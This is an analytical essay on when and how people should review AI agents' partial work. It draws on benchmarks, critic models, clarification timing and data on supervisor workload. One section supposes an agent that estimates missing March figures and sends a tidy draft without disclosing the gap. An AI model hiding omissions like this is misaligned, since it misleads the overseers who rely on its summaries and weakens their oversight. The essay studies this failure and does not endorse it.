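Whether halfway is the best time for a review depends on how soon an error becomes visible. If the agent writes an outline in the first hour, and a reader would spot a misunderstanding in it 80% of the time, reviewing it then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 9 = 1.44 hours, almost three times as much as the halfway review. Some errors only become visible late, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the analysis. If the chance of spotting one were (t/T)², the best time would be two-thirds of the way through, and the average saving would fall to 18 minutes.

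An agent can therefore make feedback more valuable by first producing something that exposes a likely misunderstanding. The value of a clarifying question may also depend on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying a goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway.

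Longer drafts also take longer to read. Suppose the reviewer needs three minutes for every hour of the agent's work. Subtracting this reading time moves the best moment for a review from five hours to three hours and 45 minutes. Moving the review gains only about two minutes, so the exact time matters little here.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, gave a more general result for several reviews. In their model, an agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works without a review. If every review cost the same, the best schedule would space them almost evenly. If later reviews cost more because there is more to read, the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow, which puts more reviews near the start. If the cost rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come as early as possible.

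Some steps are also riskier than others. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, give each step its own chance of going wrong. When a check reveals a problem, the user looks through the steps since the last point they approved to find the first error, and the agent redoes the work from there. Zhou and colleagues then compute which checkpoints minimise the total expected time.

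In their five-step example, the first two steps each fail 30% of the time, and the other three each fail 10% or 15% of the time. Once the first step has passed a check, the best plan is to check again after the second and third steps and then let the agent run to the end. Checking at even intervals would waste time on the safer steps.

Irreversible steps can matter more than any of this. Suppose that at hour three of the ten-hour task, the agent emails its findings to customers, and wrong findings would cause another 20 hours of problems. A review just before the email has only a 30% chance of catching the error, but catching it saves 7 hours of work as well as those 20 hours. The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.3 × 27 = 1.62 hours. A review at hour five, after the agent has sent the email, has an expected saving of half an hour.

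In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic similarly asks the model to give proper weight to irreversible outcomes. It also asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task where possible, because a half-finished action can be worse than one completed or never started.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. But a long task can involve hundreds of actions. If each action had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 200 actions would have about an 80% chance of including at least one that was. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending messages or making payments, so a designer could require a review before those actions and let the agent take most of the others without one.

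## What happens when agents get feedback on unfinished work

Reviewing an agent's unfinished work helps only if the reviewer says what is wrong and the agent can fix it. Researchers tested parts of this process in 2026, but mostly with clarifying questions or complete drafts, and seldom with unfinished work.

### Asking for facts and reacting to plans

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes Ask2Decide, a benchmark that includes both clarifying questions and feedback on a draft. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and some records, but a few facts are missing or out of date, and only an operator knows them. In one task the agent plans rides for two vehicles, and the records don't show that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. The agent can learn this by asking when vehicle 1 has to return, but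 not by asking "any other constraints?", because the operator answers only questions about a specific object.

The agent then submits a plan. If the operator rejects it, the agent can revise it up to twice. The operator is judging the agent's work, though as a complete draft rather than a partial one.

The researchers scored each plan by its loss, which is 0 for the best possible plan, 0.2 for a workable plan that costs 20% more, and 1 for an unworkable plan. Four models played the agent, and another model played the operator, imitating how real people had replied earlier in the study.

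| Model | Questions per task | Loss with all facts given | Loss of first plan, facts missing | Loss after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

Missing facts caused many more unworkable plans than poor planning did. When the agents had to ask for the facts, 58% of GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans and 98% of GLM-5.3 Flash's were unworkable.

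Revision reduced the loss by between 0.18 and 0.37. That was about two-thirds of the difference between planning with and without the missing facts for DeepSeek, and about a third for GPT-6.1 Sol. GLM improved a lot although it asked almost nothing. An agent learns from a rejection that it has missed something, even if it never thought to ask.

The agents were also poor at choosing what to ask about. Many of the important facts had a twin that sounded just as important but didn't affect the best plan. In the task with two vehicles, for example, vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but knowing this doesn't change the best plan. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the twins.

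On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, but by its first plan it had learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Revision reduced its loss only from 0.88 to 0.82. Tang and colleagues suggest that feedback does little when the problem is too hard. Difficulty can't be the main reason here, because GPT-6.1 Sol's loss on the same tasks was only 0.07 when it knew all the facts.

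A more likely reason is that two rejections didn't reveal enough. These tasks averaged about 3.5 facts that mattered, so an agent that knew 37% of them was still missing about two. In tests against the human replies, the simulated operator responded to a wrong plan without giving the correcting fact about half the time. An agent could therefore fix one mistake and still submit an unworkable plan.

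Feedback appears to help more in the sessions with real people. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek as the agent. About 33% of the agent's first plans were unworkable, compared with 8% of its final ones. When the agent had every fact from the start, 6% of its first plans were unworkable, so on these tasks a person's reaction to a draft nearly made up for the missing information.

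However, software checked each plan against the true conditions, so the participants didn't have to find the mistake themselves, as a manager would. Even then, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user did this 7% of the time, so tests that rely on one may overstate how informative people's feedback will be.

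### Right or wrong, with no explanation

A rejection without a reason is much like a mark of "incorrect". In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much such marks help models. Six models attempted tasks from five benchmarks and could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, how much credit it had earned. In the other, the model was told only that its answer had been saved.

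The table shows how many percentage points the success rate gained from the attempts after the first.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Gain without a score | Gain with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 8.4 | 12.4 |
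| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 5.3 | 7.5 |

The score had a statistically significant effect on eventual success on only the first two benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, the larger part of the gain came from trying again. But on TerminalBench, models needed only five submissions to reach 90% of the total gain with a score, compared with 14 without one.

These figures probably understate how much a score would help in practice. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On HealthBench, models without a score often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Someone who received only the last answer would have got the worse one, whereas with a score the model could have stopped at the good one. The counting rule made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer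 kept it.

Unlike a human reviewer's feedback, a score of this kind is always accurate and arrives at once, but it doesn't explain anything, and someone has to work out in advance what counts as correct. It can also be given for 999 drafts, which is more than any manager would read. The closest equivalent in ordinary work is a set of software tests, which a coding agent can run after every change without interrupting anyone. There are no such tests for the analyst's report on cancelled subscriptions.

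### A critic that can be wrong

A second AI model can comment on an agent's work when no test exists. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) studies when such a comment is worth requesting. Before each action, the paper's agent estimates how likely each permitted action is to be the right one, and it consults the second model only if it is unsure.

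The measure of doubt has two parts. The first is normalised entropy, which is 0 when the agent gives one action all the probability and 1 when it gives every action the same probability. The second adds a full point if the top two actions are nearly tied. If the agent gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, the entropy is 0.78 and the near-tie brings the total to 1.78. If the probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, the total is 0.36. With a threshold of 1, the agent would consult the critic in the first case and act alone in the second.

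On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the success rate rose from 24.6% to 78.3%, and the agent used about as much computation as one without a critic. But the system also retrained the agent on its own successful runs, so the rise doesn't measure how much the critic's comments helped on their own. The main experiments used small, older models with seven or eight billion parameters, and a stronger agent may make fewer mistakes for a critic to find.

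Park and colleagues justify the threshold with an approximation. The expected benefit of a comment is the chance that the agent is about to make a mistake, times the chance that the critic corrects it, times the value of the correction. If the critic corrects half of all mistakes, and each correction adds 10 points while each comment subtracts 1, the agent should consult the critic whenever its chance of a mistake is above 20%.

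This leaves out the harm a critic can do when the agent was right. Suppose the critic also talks the agent out of 10% of its correct choices, at a loss of 10 points each. If e is the chance that the agent is about to make a mistake, then:

expected gain = 10 × [0.5e − 0.1(1 − e)] − 1

The agent should now consult the critic only when e is above 33%. When e is below about 17%, the comments do more harm than good even if there is no penalty for asking. An agent that is right 95% of the time would lose an average of 0.7 points per comment, before any penalty for asking, so frequent feedback from a fallible critic can make a good agent worse.

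The danger is greatest when the agent does whatever the critic suggests. Park and colleagues' agent does this whenever it consults the critic and the suggested action is permitted. It has no step for comparing the critic's reasons with its own and keeping its first choice.

A model critic also differs from a human reviewer. In most of these experiments, the critic was the same model as the agent and saw the same task, but had different instructions. It might detect a faulty step, but it had no access to a preference that the manager had never written down.

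There is less evidence about how agents respond when the mistaken reviewer is a person. Tang et al. and McFadyen et al. set out to give their agents true information, so their results don't show how often an agent would give in to a manager who was wrong. Suppose the manager remembers last year's cancellation rate as 8% and tells the agent to correct the 11% in its draft. The agent should show the manager where the 11% came from before changing it. Researchers could test this by attaching a wrong correction to a random half of the correct drafts, then counting how often the agent questions the correction and how often it makes the draft wrong.

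### The stage at which a fact arrives

True information can also come too late. Gulati and colleagues studied the timing of clarifications by removing something important from the instructions for 84 task variants. The missing piece was the goal (such as what the agent should produce), an input (such as which data to use), a rule, or background knowledge.

The agent couldn't ask for the missing information. The researchers supplied it at a fixed point, in a message written as though the user had just remembered it. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions and with no clarification. Each model tried each version three times.

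The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools in tasks of 6 to 20 actions, and SWE-Bench Pro tests software repair.

| Benchmark and missing piece | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
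| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

The finding that agents must learn the goal within the first 10% of a task comes from MCP-Atlas, where 10% is the first action or two. Timing matters much less in software repair, where agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it.

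Part of this difference may come from the design. Some of the software tasks took only one action with full instructions, so all five clarifications arrived at the same moment. This would make timing seem to matter less than it does. Each row also covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, which may be why some agents did better with a late clarification than with full instructions.

Gulati and colleagues write in their summary that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their figures support this only in some cases. The clearest case in the table is on MCP-Atlas, where clarifying the input 90% of the way through the task reduced the success rate from 33% to 25%, a difference of about two successes. In software repair, every late clarification was better than none, whichever kind of information was missing. A third benchmark, which simulates office work, was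 too hard to show much about timing, because agents succeeded less than 30% of the time even with full instructions.

These experiments tested missing facts, but they are also relevant to interim feedback. A manager who sees half a report and says "That isn't the question I meant" is supplying a missing goal. The calculation that favoured a halfway review assumed that the agent would then start again and get it right. On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal halfway succeeded 44% of the time, barely more than agents that never learned it. If long tasks work the same way, a reviewer who finds a misunderstanding should consider giving the task to a fresh agent with better instructions rather than asking the first one to repair its work.

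When agents could choose when to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. In a separate test, three models each completed 100 sessions on seven office tasks with incomplete instructions, and this time they could ask a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, which is debatable because every request was incomplete. The clearer problem is that it asked late. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

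### What the agent leaves out

Someone reviewing an agent's unfinished work usually relies on the agent's summary, because reading every file and action would take far longer. But the summary can leave out what the reviewer most needs to know.

In Ask2Decide, software checked the plan itself, so an omission of this kind couldn't hide a bad plan. A manager, however, may have only the draft and what the agent says about it.

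Suppose the agent writing about cancelled subscriptions can't open the file for March. It estimates the March figures from February and April, and sends the manager a tidy draft that doesn't mention the problem. If the manager approves the draft, the review has done some harm, because the manager is now more confident in the report and may not look at those figures again.

This failure affects interim feedback more than clarifying questions. When an agent asks where the March file is, the manager learns that the agent can't find it, but when it asks whether a draft looks all right, the manager learns only what the agent put in the draft. A manager could reduce the risk by asking, for example, that each draft come with a list of the files the agent couldn't open and the figures it estimated, though the agent might leave something out of that list too.

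### Whether anyone reads it

Even a complete account is useless if the reviewer approves it without reading. The best evidence on how much there is to read comes from Anthropic, where employees use the company's own agents heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents wrote.

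Few people could spend 20 hours a week reading and still do the rest of their job, so employees presumably skim or skip much of the material. But the 20-hour figure estimates how long the reading would take. It doesn't measure how much people read or whether they read more carefully before approving something important.

Agents' requests also compete for employees' attention. One employee's complaint became the headline of a news report, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, Fortin (2026) reports that another employee compared the work to babysitting. Urgent requests were hard to tell from minor ones. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of their agents, which also takes time.

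Fortin writes that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person to answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez makes the weaker claim that this waiting accounted for 80% of the delays. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, read the study as showing that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which fits Fortin's version better. Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

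Usage data from OpenAI show how uneven the burden is. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI*, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on a day in June 2026, which one person could plausibly follow. Employees at the 99th percentile recently had about 71 hours of agent work a day. If they work eight hours, that is almost nine hours of agent work for every hour of their own. Use outside OpenAI was much lower. The data don't measure how closely anyone checked the results.

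People may be willing to supervise more agents if they have better tools. In a user study of *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for monitoring several coding agents at once, participants felt comfortable supervising an average of 4.00 agents, up from 2.56. But comfort is a poor guide to how well people review the agents' work. A tool that presents each agent's work clearly could help people catch more mistakes, or it could make them feel in control while they read less of it. To find out which, researchers would have to plant errors in the work and count how many participants catch.

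### How often to check in

The best argument for frequent check-ins is that agents often don't know what they have missed. In Ask2Decide, having a plan rejected helped even the model that asked almost no questions. An early check-in also limits the work an agent does on a wrong assumption. In the simulated office tasks, Gulati and colleagues found that agents had wasted none of their actions by the time a clarification arrived 10% of the way through, but up to 22% by the time one arrived 90% of the way through.

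A check-in that early may come before there is much to judge, though, so a clarifying question about the goal suits that stage better.

The main argument against frequent check-ins concerns people's time. Suppose a five-hour session is idle 80% of the time because the agent stops eight times and waits half an hour at each stop. Removing half of the stops would shorten the session to three hours. This is worthwhile unless the four missing check-ins would together have saved more than two hours of rework on average. If nobody needs the result that day, the waiting hardly matters.

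More check-ins may also make each one less useful. A person who answers eight requests in an afternoon has less time to look for mistakes in each one, and may start replying "fine" or "no, that's wrong" without explaining. In Tang and colleagues' study, people already left out the fact needed to correct the plan in 43% of their replies to wrong plans, even though software pointed out that the plans were wrong.

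None of these studies randomly varied how often a person reviewed an agent's partial work, so they can't identify the best number of check-ins. An experiment could give many agents the same long task and assign each one to no review, one early review or several spread through the task. It would need to record the reviewers' time as well as the quality of the finished reports. The reviewers should also have other work, because frequent check-ins would look better than they are likely to be in an office if each reviewer had only one agent and nothing else to do.
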